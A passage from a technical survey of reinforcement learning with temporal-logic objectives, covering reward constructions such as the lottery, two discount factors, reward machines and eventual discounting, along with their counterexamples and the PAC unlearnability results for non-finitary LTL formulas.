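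The theorem is false. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. ("Omega-regular" goals are a class slightly larger than LTL.) The first counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. In each cell the robot can *rest* or *go*, and *go* moves it along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1 − p. It must settle for ever in either g₀ or g₁ without entering the forbidden cell. It can do this by going once and then resting.

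The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁, each with its own reward. An agent that learns from the g₀ reward gains nothing by settling in g₁, so if it lands there it moves on and risks the forbidden cell. It ends in g₀ with probability 1/(2 − p), and an agent that learns from the g₁ reward ends in g₁ with probability 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5 both probabilities are two thirds, so the method finds no policy that succeeds with probability 1, although one exists. The mistake is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. It assumes that a single pair accepts every set of states in which the satisfying policy can end up.

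The second counterexample needs only one pair, with R empty. One action is certain to satisfy the formula. Another may fail to satisfy it but, if it succeeds, lets the robot collect its reward more often. A robot that maximises average reward chooses the risky action when its probability of success is above one half.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, work out the discounted version. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent visits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses B when α > 1/(1 + γ). They write that the agent chooses B for every γ once α exceeds one half, but this is true only in the limit as γ approaches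 1. With α = 0.6, the agent correctly chooses A only if γ is below two thirds. Raising γ fixed the error in the example with two routes to the dock, but it causes the error here. As γ approaches 1, the discounted ranking approaches the ranking by average reward, which depends on how often the visits occur, whereas GF p requires only that they never stop.

### A small chance of finishing at every visit

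Hahn and colleagues replaced both the automaton and the reward. A Büchi automaton has a single set of accepting transitions and accepts a run that takes them infinitely often, so there are no pairs to choose between and no states to penalise. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, such as FG p. Nondeterministic ones can, but choosing the right transition may require knowing the future, which an agent doesn't.

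A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton restricts the guessing. It starts in a part without accepting transitions and can jump to a second part, where everything is deterministic. For FG *dock*, the robot can jump at any time to a state called *settled*. After the jump, every step at the dock is an accepting transition, and one step away from it leads to a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. The jump is an extra action in the product MDP. A robot that jumps too early fails, even if it later docks forever. But a policy that makes the same moves and jumps later succeeds, so the highest achievable probability is unchanged. In the four-cell example, the robot can see where it has landed before jumping to "settled in g₀" or "settled in g₁".

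The construction has four steps.

1. Form the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the formula.
2. Add an absorbing state, *success*.
3. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. At every accepting transition, send the agent to *success* with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of all the original outcomes by ζ.
4. Give a reward of 1 for entering *success* and nothing else, without discounting.

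A run with k accepting transitions reaches *success* with probability 1 − ζᵏ. With ζ = 0.99, that probability is 0.096 after ten visits to the landing and 0.634 after a hundred. If the robot keeps returning forever, the probability is 1, whether it visits every second step or once a year, so the gamble in the second counterexample no longer offers an advantage.

A policy's score is therefore never below its satisfaction probability, but it can be above it, because runs that fail in the end still get some credit for the accepting transitions they made on the way. Hahn and colleagues bound this excess. Take a deterministic policy that looks only at the product state. Let a be its satisfaction probability and f the average number of accepting transitions before a run enters the set of states where it will stay for ever. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), the score p satisfies

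a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

There are finitely many such policies. Let f_max be the largest f among them, and let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. Suppose (1 − ζ)f_max < δ. Then a policy that is not optimal for the formula scores less than a + δ. An optimal policy has a satisfaction probability of at least a + δ, and its score is at least that probability. Every policy that maximises the reward therefore maximises the satisfaction probability.

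If the condition on ζ isn't met, the policy with the highest score may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose that a robot has to visit a landing infinitely often and can use either of two staircases. The first always collapses after ten visits. The second has a 0.05 probability of being open and never collapsing; otherwise it is closed from the start and the robot never reaches the landing. The first staircase satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.05, but at ζ = 0.99 their scores are 0.096 and 0.05, so the robot chooses the first. It chooses the second only if ζ is above about 0.995.

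If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, since a policy can score 1 only if none of its runs end in failure. In practice, a low ζ can make such a policy harder to learn. Hahn and colleagues tested a problem with two chains of states. The first had many accepting transitions but ended in failure, and the second had none until it reached a place where the agent could satisfy the formula forever. At low values of ζ, a learner with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps could not distinguish the chains. At ζ = 0.5, for example, a failed run with 20 accepting transitions scores 0.999999, almost the same as a successful run. The learner mixed the two chains and succeeded half the time, until at a higher ζ its success rate jumped to 1. Its estimate for the first chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

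They ran the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples, and a model checker with full knowledge of each environment confirmed the probabilities that the learner found. Their software also handles the waiting robot, for which an accepting action and an idle one both have value 1. It chooses at random among tied actions, so the agent takes the accepting one infinitely often with probability 1.

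A high ζ delays rewards. The agent makes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average before it receives anything, which is 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. At that value, even an agent that makes an accepting transition at every step has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing a reward in an 80-step episode. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, identify this delay as the drawback of their construction and propose a shaped reward that amounts to a biased form of discounting. It replaces the random reward with its expected value. At each accepting transition, the agent receives 1 − ζ for certain, instead of a 1 − ζ chance of receiving 1 and stopping, and all later rewards are multiplied by ζ. After k accepting transitions, its total is (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᵏ, which equals the expected total under the original reward,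 but the agent now receives its first reward at the first accepting transition.

### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discounts at every step, but at two different rates. It also uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, but with accepting states instead of accepting transitions.

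| Product state s | Reward R(s) | Discount factor Γ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| not accepting | 0 | γ |

The return of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …

and γ_B depends on γ in such a way that both approach 1 while

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. One choice that works is 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ), which pairs γ = 0.9999 with γ_B = 0.99.

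The reason for the condition is easiest to see on a run that starts in an accepting state and comes back to one every n steps for ever. Its return V satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ⁻¹V, so

V = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

The run satisfies the formula, so V should be 1. The table compares a single discount factor of 0.99 with the values that Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Steps between visits | γ_B = γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
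|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.504 |

With two discount factors, the agent loses little by returning slowly, as long as the number of steps per round is small compared with 1/(1 − γ) divided by the hundred or so visits in the horizon set by γ_B. This condition fails at 1,000 steps per round. A failing run has the opposite error, because it can earn too much. If it gets stuck after m steps, it can still have earned up to 1 − γ_B^m, which goes to zero only if γ_B also approaches 1.

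Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, under the limit condition, every policy's value converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. So above some threshold γ′, a policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability. Their proof requires γ′ to be large enough that each policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half of d_min, the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies.

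In their first experiment, a robot on a grid moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. It had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and avoid the unsafe ones. After 100,000 episodes it had learned to take a detour, because the shortest route carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. In the second experiment, a robot in a nursery had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to fetch an adult whenever the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The learned policy satisfied the formula in this experiment too.

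Several related schemes appeared at about the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) build the product with a limit-deterministic automaton while the agent explores, and allow the labels of places to be random too. They claim that the learned policy maximises the satisfaction probability asymptotically. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) describe the scheme as a constant reward in good states with a constant discount factor and call it technically flawed, citing another paper by Hahn's group. The choice between A and B above shows how such a reward goes wrong.

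*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) deals with rewards that are too rare. If a robot has to visit five places in turn forever, an ordinary Büchi automaton may accept only once per round. The paper's automaton has several accepting sets and tracks which ones remain to be visited in the current round, so the agent can earn a reward at each. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) returns to Rabin automata for an agent that faces an opponent. It makes the index of the Rabin pair part of the state, so nobody has to pick a pair in advance, and the number of states grows only linearly with the number of pairs.

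### Reward machines

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, can express the same kinds of sequence, loop and condition as a finite automaton. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a reward machine as a finite set U of machine states, a start state u₀ and two functions. The first, δ_U, gives the next machine state when the agent moves from s to s′ by action a. The second, δ_R, assigns a reward function to each pair of successive machine states, and that function sets the reward for the move.

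For ¬*stairs* U *dock*, the machine is the three-state dock automaton with a reward of 1 on the move from *pending* to *accepting*. A designer could put the same reward on the product MDP, but a reward machine also lets the learner see how the reward is computed. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, observe that learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, even though someone had to program it. A learner that can see the machine can use it to split the task into stages or derive intermediate rewards. It can also learn about several task states from one move. When the robot goes from the hall to the stairs while the task is *pending*, the learner can use the machine to work out what would have happened if the task had already been *rejecting*, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that such methods need fewer samples and find better policies.

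In 2019, Alberto Camacho and colleagues showed how to translate tasks from several formal languages into reward machines, so a designer can write a formula and let a program build the machine. For a task that a finite run can complete, this gives the agent the right event to aim for. For GF *landing*, a machine can give a reward of 1 at each visit, but with an ordinary discount factor the agent again faces the choice between A and B. Reward machines give the reward the memory it needs, but they do not determine which reward values make the discounted total agree with an unbounded formula.

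### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues simplified the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues by setting the discount factor at non-accepting states to 1. In their version, called eventual discounting, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every accepting state and discounts by γ only there. Apart from a constant factor of 1 − γ, every run has the same value as in the original scheme with that setting, and the same value as in the lottery with ζ equal to γ.

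Their result puts a number on the error at any given γ, where earlier theorems described only the limit. Let O be the average number of accepting states that a policy visits on the runs that violate the formula. The policy's value, multiplied by 1 − γ, differs from its satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) × O. The learned policy therefore falls short of the highest achievable probability by at most

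2 log(1/γ) × sup O,

where sup O is the largest such average over all policies. For the two staircases, sup O is at least 10, and at γ = 0.99 a value of 10 gives a limit of 0.201. The robot's actual loss there was 0.05. To bring the limit down to 0.01, γ would have to be 0.9995.

The bound depends on which policies sup O is taken over. A randomized policy can have a robot patrol safely but throw itself down the stairs with probability η after each visit, so that it makes about 1/η visits before it fails. Since η can be arbitrarily small, sup O is infinite wherever such behaviour is possible, and the bound is vacuous. Among deterministic policies on a finite product, the largest O is finite, and at least one of these policies is always optimal. The bound is therefore usable if only deterministic policies are considered, but applying it requires knowing how long a failing policy can keep going.

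Like the formula, eventual discounting does not penalize delay. Voloshin and colleagues want this because any time penalty could lead the agent to sacrifice reliability for speed. To compensate for scarce rewards, they replay each stretch of experience as if the automaton had been in other states, much as a reward machine allows, and report that this improves learning in both discrete and continuous environments.

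### When the equation has too many solutions

Setting one discount factor to 1 has a cost that Xuan and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate values by applying a Bellman equation over and over, and they can be trusted only if the equation has one solution. Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂, which is accepting and absorbing, and action β leads to s₃, which is absorbing and not accepting. With γ = 1, the equations for the last two states are

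V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂) and V(s₃) = V(s₃).

The first equation gives V(s₂) = 1. The second is u = u, the same equation as for the robot that always waits, and any value satisfies it. A learner may therefore settle on a value of 2 for s₃, choose β and never satisfy the formula. Xuan and colleagues list four earlier papers that allow the factor to be 1, including one by Voloshin and colleagues.

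By their theorem, the solution for a fixed policy is unique if γ is below 1. If γ equals 1, uniqueness requires setting the values to 0 in every set of states that a run cannot leave and that contains no accepting state. The proof for γ = 1 considers only the moves from one accepting state to the next. Each step of this shorter chain discounts future value by γ_B, so the chain has only one solution, which determines the values of the remaining states.

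Whether a learner can meet the condition depends on where the hopeless states come from. Some are rejecting states of the automaton, which the designer knows in advance. Others belong to the environment, such as a room without an exit, and the agent can recognise them only if it knows which moves are possible. Starting every estimate at 0 keeps hopeless states at 0 under a fixed policy, but this is not enough when the agent also chooses its actions. The robot in the earlier example can wait outside the dock or enter with a 0.8 chance of success. After a lucky streak, its estimate for entering may be 0.9. Each update moves the estimate for waiting towards the larger of the two estimates, so it rises towards 0.9 as well. When the estimate for entering later falls back to 0.8, the estimate for waiting is the larger one. It is then updated towards its own value and never falls, so the robot waits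 for ever.

With γ = 0.99999 the error does fade, because each copy is slightly smaller than the original. But at a learning rate of 0.1, the robot has to wait about 118,000 times before its estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the reward match the formula more closely, but also makes such errors last longer.

### A threshold that the agent cannot compute

The sound versions of these schemes guarantee that, beyond some parameter value, the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula. That value depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learning agent doesn't know. For discounted reachability, it depends on the lengths and risks of the routes. Setting the parameters requires knowing f_max and δ for the lottery, d_min for the two discount factors, and a limit on O for eventual discounting. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic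 Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* likewise proves only that a suitable γ′ exists.

A wrong guess can be expensive. Let the robot's goal be G *safe* ∧ GF *landing*, and let it choose once between two wings of a building. In the old wing it can patrol at once, but after each visit to the landing it falls with probability e. The new wing is free of danger, but its door opens with probability 0.9 and otherwise locks the robot out for good. If e is positive, the old wing satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the new wing with probability 0.9. The lottery scores the new wing at 0.9 for every ζ and the old wing at

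(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − e)).

This is the formula for G_c *safe* in geometric LTL, with ζ in place of c. At any fixed ζ, the robot is in effect trying to stay safe until a random deadline, counted in visits to the landing instead of steps. With e = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99, the old wing scores 0.910, so the robot chooses certain failure over a 90 per cent chance of success. To choose correctly, it needs a ζ above 0.9911, or above 0.999991 if e is one in a million. As e shrinks further, the required value approaches 1. If e is 0, the old wing is the right choice at every ζ.

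A designer can raise the parameter during training. It will eventually pass the threshold in any environment, but the agent cannot detect from its experience that this has happened. Xuan and colleagues describe the two factors of Bozkurt and colleagues as converging to 1 in this way. Other work replaces discounting with average reward, as in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

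## 2021: proofs of what cannot be learned or translated

In 2021, two groups independently proved that part of the difficulty with unbounded formulas comes from the formulas themselves, so better rewards or parameters cannot remove it. Yang and colleagues worked out exactly which LTL formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee that holds in every environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) ruled out several kinds of translation from formulas to rewards. Alur, Bastani and Jothimurugan, who wrote it with Bansal, later worked on discounted LTL.

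### What the guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a number of samples N fixed in advance, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but the same N must work for all transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward.

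**Theorem (Yang, Littman and Carbin).** An LTL formula has a PAC guarantee over all environments if and only if it is finitary.

So there is a guarantee for "stay safe for 100 steps" but not for G *safe*, F *dock*, ¬*stairs* U *dock*, GF *landing* or FG *dock*.

Yang and colleagues give the learner more freedom than a real robot would have. It can sample the outcome of any action in any state without first reaching that state, and its final policy may use the whole history. The impossibility result therefore also covers learners that must reach a state before sampling from it. The definition requires N to grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but the proof also rules out bounds that grow faster.

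### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments, illustrated here with the robot's dock. The robot stands in a hall with two buttons. Pressing a button usually does nothing, but with probability p it moves the robot either to the dock or into a pit, where it stays forever.

| Button | When it works in building 1 | When it works in building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Dock | Pit |
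| Right | Pit | Dock |

The goal is F *dock*. Always pressing the correct button docks the robot with probability 1 in either building, but the robot doesn't know which building it is in.

**Step 1.** For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. With probability 1, some button press eventually works. Until then the buildings behave identically, so the robot presses the same buttons with the same probabilities in both. Whichever button finally works leads to the dock in one building and the pit in the other. So if ε is below one half, no policy can be within ε of the best in both buildings.

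**Step 2.** Suppose that none of the N samples shows a button working. Such samples are equally likely in both buildings, so the learner produces each policy with the same probability in both. Each policy is good enough in at most one building, so the learner's chances of producing a good enough policy in the two buildings add up to at most 1. In at least one building, the chance is therefore at most one half.

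**Step 3.** The probability that no sample shows a working button is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In the less favourable building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The guarantee requires this to be no more than δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the minimum number of samples is:

| p | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

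The buildings have three states and two actions for every value of p, so nothing that N may depend on changes as p shrinks. Whatever N an algorithm uses, the guarantee fails for some small enough p.

The buildings in which the learner fails are unusual. If p is one in a million, even a robot that knows the correct button has to press it a million times on average to dock. Over the first 100 presses, the correct button gives it a 0.01 per cent chance of docking, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference in that time. But F *dock* has no time limit, so the correct button scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.

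### From "eventually" to every non-finitary formula

The same two buildings also show that the goal "never enter the pit" cannot be learned, since a robot that doesn't end in the pit ends at the dock. To cover all the remaining formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern that can continue for any length of time without determining whether the formula is satisfied.

An *uncommittable word* for a formula is an infinite sequence of label sets that begins with a finite part wₐ and then repeats a finite part w_b forever. There must also be finite parts w_c and w_d such that stopping after any number of repetitions of w_b, then adding w_c and repeating w_d forever, reverses whether the formula is true. The same w_c and w_d must work for every number of repetitions.

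For F *dock*, the sequence in which the robot is never at the dock is uncommittable, because the formula is false of it but a visit to the dock, however late, would make the formula true. For GF *landing*, the sequence in which the robot is at the landing at every step is uncommittable, because the formula is true of it but would be false if the robot left, however late, and never returned.

An uncommittable word yields a new pair of environments. The robot first passes through states labelled wₐ and then goes round a loop labelled w_b. At the end of each round it chooses one of two actions. With probability 1 − p it goes round again. Otherwise, one action leads to a region where w_b repeats forever, and the other leads to a region where w_c is followed by endless repetitions of w_d. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which region. A run satisfies the formula exactly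 when it enters the correct region, so the learner again has to find out which action leads there, and the same lower bound on N applies.

The remaining step is to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee property and a safety property, so a non-finitary formula fails to be at least one of these.

Suppose the formula is not a guarantee property. Then its deterministic Rabin automaton must have an accepting cycle that can be reached from the start state and from which a rejecting cycle can be reached. Otherwise, every run that reached an accepting cycle would be sure to satisfy the formula, so a finite observation could confirm that the formula holds, and it would be a guarantee property. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle give wₐ, those on the cycle give w_b, those on the path from there to the rejecting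 cycle give w_c, and those on the rejecting cycle give w_d. For a formula that is not a safety property, the same argument works with accepting and rejecting swapped.

### Why a time limit restores the guarantee

If the robot in the hall has only 100 presses, the correct button succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. When p is at most 0.001, this is less than 0.1, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best. When p is larger, 1,609 presses show a working button with probability at least 0.8, and a learner that guesses when it has seen no working button is wrong with probability at most 0.1. For ε = δ = 0.1, 1,609 samples are therefore enough at every value of p, because a p too small to detect reliably also has little effect on success within 100 presses.

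For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to one that others had solved.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton for finite sequences. Because the formula is finitary, the automaton has no loops except at its final states.
2. Form the product with the environment, and pay 1 when the automaton first accepts. As in the countdown construction, the expected total reward is the satisfaction probability.
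3. Let H be the longest path from the automaton's start to a final state. No reward can arrive later than that, so the task is to maximise total reward over H steps.
4. Apply an algorithm that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019, which has a PAC guarantee for such tasks.

Leaving out logarithmic factors other than the one in δ, the number of samples is at most of the order of

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ),

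where |S| counts the states of the product and |A| the actions. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For any one formula its size is a constant, so the guarantee stands, but the constant may be enormous. A simple countdown needs only about one automaton state per step. Doubling the deadline then doubles both |S| and H, which multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by 64.

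These are upper limits, and a good learner may need far fewer samples, but some growth is unavoidable. In the two buildings with a limit of k presses, let p be 1/k. When k is large, the correct button succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, and no policy can be within 0.1 of the best in both buildings. For δ = 0.1, the lower bound is then about 1.6 × k samples. An objective with a deadline of a million steps is therefore finitary, but the guarantee requires at least about 1.6 million samples.

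### Fifteen algorithms on the two buttons

Yang and colleagues also tested existing methods. They paired each of five schemes for turning formulas into rewards with each of three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA), which made 15 methods. The schemes were Sadigh and colleagues' rewards on automaton states, Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors, and three from Hahn's group, including the lottery.

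The first test used the formula F *h* in the two-button environment, where *h* is the good absorbing state. They used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they ran a method repeatedly to estimate how often its policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability, stopping once the estimate's standard deviation was at most 0.01.

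At each p, the success rate of the two-discount scheme with Q-learning rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. When p was smaller, the rise came at larger sample sizes. The other methods gave similar results, as did tests in a second environment, a grid with cells that permanently trap the agent. Moves in that grid failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the slowest methods received up to 150,000 samples.

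The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate as growing exponentially. Since p fell by a constant factor from each setting to the next, growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential across the settings. The theorem's lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. The experiment could not have proved the impossibility, which covers every possible algorithm and arbitrarily small p, but it does show that the methods in use at the time depend on p over quite ordinary values. A user who doesn't know p cannot tell which of the five curves applies, and therefore doesn't know when to stop sampling.

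### Rewards that no designer can choose in advance

Alur and colleagues asked whether a program could convert formulas into rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. The program receives the states, actions, initial state, labels and formula. Its output is an *optimality-preserving translation* if every policy that is best for the output is also best for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities. Earlier examples had shown that particular rewards fail at particular discount factors. Their first theorem shows that no program can produce such a translation using discounted rewards, even for a goal as simple as F *dock*.

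The counterexample has a start, a dock, a waiting room and a dead end. Action a₁ leads to the dock with probability p₁ and otherwise to the dead end. Action a₂ leads to the waiting room, where the robot stays at each step with probability p₃ and otherwise moves to the dock.

Let p₁ and p₃ both be 1 at first. Then a₁ is certain to succeed and a₂ leaves the robot in the waiting room forever, so the rewards must give a₁ a higher discounted total, by some gap d. Now make p₃ slightly less than 1. A robot that chooses a₂ will then dock with probability 1, though after a very long wait. Because of discounting, nearly all of its total comes from some first T steps. If p₃ is close enough to 1, the robot almost certainly spends all those steps in the waiting room, so its total hardly changes. Then make p₁ slightly less than 1, which hardly changes the total for a₁. If both changes are small enough,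 the gap shrinks by less than d and a₁ still has the higher total, even though a₂ is now better under the formula because it succeeds with probability 1 rather than p₁.

The designer has to choose the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities, and the proof shows that for any choice, there are probabilities under which it fails. The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine being finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety goals.

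Limit-average reward does better. If a machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot has docked, the expected average reward equals the probability of F *dock*, and a similar machine works for G *safe*. But no single machine that reads only labels works for GF *landing* in all environments. For example, a machine might give a reward of 1 per step as long as the last visit to the landing was at most 200 steps ago. A robot that visits every 10,000 steps for ever satisfies the formula but has an average reward of about 0.02. It would score lower than a robot that takes a 10 per cent risk of never reaching the landing to visit more often.

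A larger machine can run longer without a visit before it repeats a state, but any finite machine that sees no visits eventually enters a loop. The average reward on that loop must be lower than the average for a robot that is always at the landing, or never visiting would score just as well. In an environment where visits are rare enough, the average reward falls almost to the loop's average, and a small gamble on more frequent visits then scores higher. Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation could build a different machine for each set of states, actions and labels.

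### Changing the environment as well as the goal

Many schemes in use also change the environment. The lottery, for example, adds an absorbing state. Alur and colleagues allow any such change as long as the learner can simulate the new environment by sampling from the old one. They also show that using two discount factors is equivalent to combining a lottery with a single discount factor. In states with the smaller factor γ_B, the simulator ends the run with probability 1 − γ_B/γ, and rescaling the rewards corrects for the remaining difference. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, it ends the run at about 1 per cent of visits to accepting states.

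They left open whether a reduction of this kind can preserve the best policies for every LTL formula without depending on the transition probabilities. They did rule out a stronger property, robustness, which matters because learners usually find policies that are only nearly best. A reduction is *robust* if, for every ε > 0, there is some ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best for the reward is within ε of the best for the formula. Even if ε′ may depend on the transition probabilities, no reduction from safety goals to discounted reward is robust when it takes a bounded number of real steps for each simulated one. According to the paper, the same holds for reachability goals such as F *dock*.

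The proof relies on the jump between zero risk and almost zero risk. There is an environment M such that, for every δ > 0, some M′ has transition probabilities within δ of those of M, but the best policies for G *safe* in M′ satisfy it with probability 0 in M. Suppose a robust reduction existed. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, so it gives M and M′ the same rewards and changes them in the same way, which keeps the new environments close to each other. Discounted reward varies smoothly with the probabilities, so a policy that maximizes reward in the new M′ nearly maximizes it in the new M. By robustness, that policy is nearly best for G *safe* in M. But a robust reduction also preserves best policies, so the same policy is best for G *safe* in M′ and therefore satisfies G *safe* with probability 0 in M. This is a contradiction, because the best policy in M satisfies it with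 probability 1.

Alur and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that doesn't use rewards cannot have a PAC guarantee for safety goals either. In their version of the guarantee, the algorithm proposes a policy after each sample, and with high probability at most N of these policies are more than ε worse than an optimal one.

The proof uses a robot that can stay in room A or move permanently to room B. In one building, A is safe and B carries a tiny risk of a fall at each step. In the other building, the risks are reversed. For ε below one half, no policy is good enough in both. If the risk is small enough, the first 2N + 1 samples contain no fall with probability at least 0.9, and the learner sees what it would see in a building with no danger. For N = 1,000, a risk of one in 20,000 is small enough. Each of the learner's 2N + 1 policies is wrong for at least one building, so the same run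 cannot have at most N wrong policies for the first building and at most N for the second. If the learner could guarantee at most N wrong policies in either building with probability at least 0.9, each of these outcomes would be at least 80 per cent likely in the harmless building, which is impossible because they cannot both occur.

This theorem shows that some safety formula is unlearnable in the PAC sense. Yang and colleagues point out that their own theorem goes further, because it applies to each non-finitary formula individually and so gives the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas. The safety result also implies that limit-average reward has no general PAC guarantee, since this kind of reward can express G *safe* exactly.

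### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Rewards can fail to capture a task even when the environment is fully known. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers rewards that depend only on the latest state, action and next state. In the paper, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Each type includes tasks that no such reward can capture.

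One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller example, where an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal for some reward, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so choosing the same action twice is optimal too.

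Given an environment and a task, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and produce it if so. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from one of them in a single action, visits every state. It then solves a linear program for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of policies in each setting, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

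They also found tasks for which each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them, even though the environments share the same states and actions. The first theorem of Alur and colleagues has the same structure, because there too the reward must be chosen without knowing the transition probabilities.

Memory removes some of these limits. A reward machine can store the agent's first direction and give a reward of 1 per step until the agent turns, and 0 from then on. An agent that maximises this reward never turns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple enlargement of the state also resolves the two-state example. Using several rewards at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a multidimensional reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

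Memory doesn't help if the reward has to reproduce a formula's whole ranking of policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the policy rankings they can express, and finds that LTL and limit-average reward can express some rankings that discounted reward machines cannot. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another carries some risk each time the robot takes it. Under G *safe*, a policy that never takes the risky action scores 1, and all policies that take it at each step with some fixed positive probability tie at 0. The discounted total changes continuously with that probability, so if it is the same for all the risky policies, it must be the same for the safe one too. A designer who only wants the safe policy to rank first can still use an ordinary discounted reward here, but the risky policies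 will no longer tie.

### What the theorems leave open

The PAC theorems concern a single number of samples that has to suffice in all environments. A designer who knows that the buttons in the hall work at least once in a thousand presses needs only 1,609 samples for a 90 per cent chance of finding the correct one. (Other algorithms obtain guarantees from similar knowledge, such as the smallest positive transition probability.)

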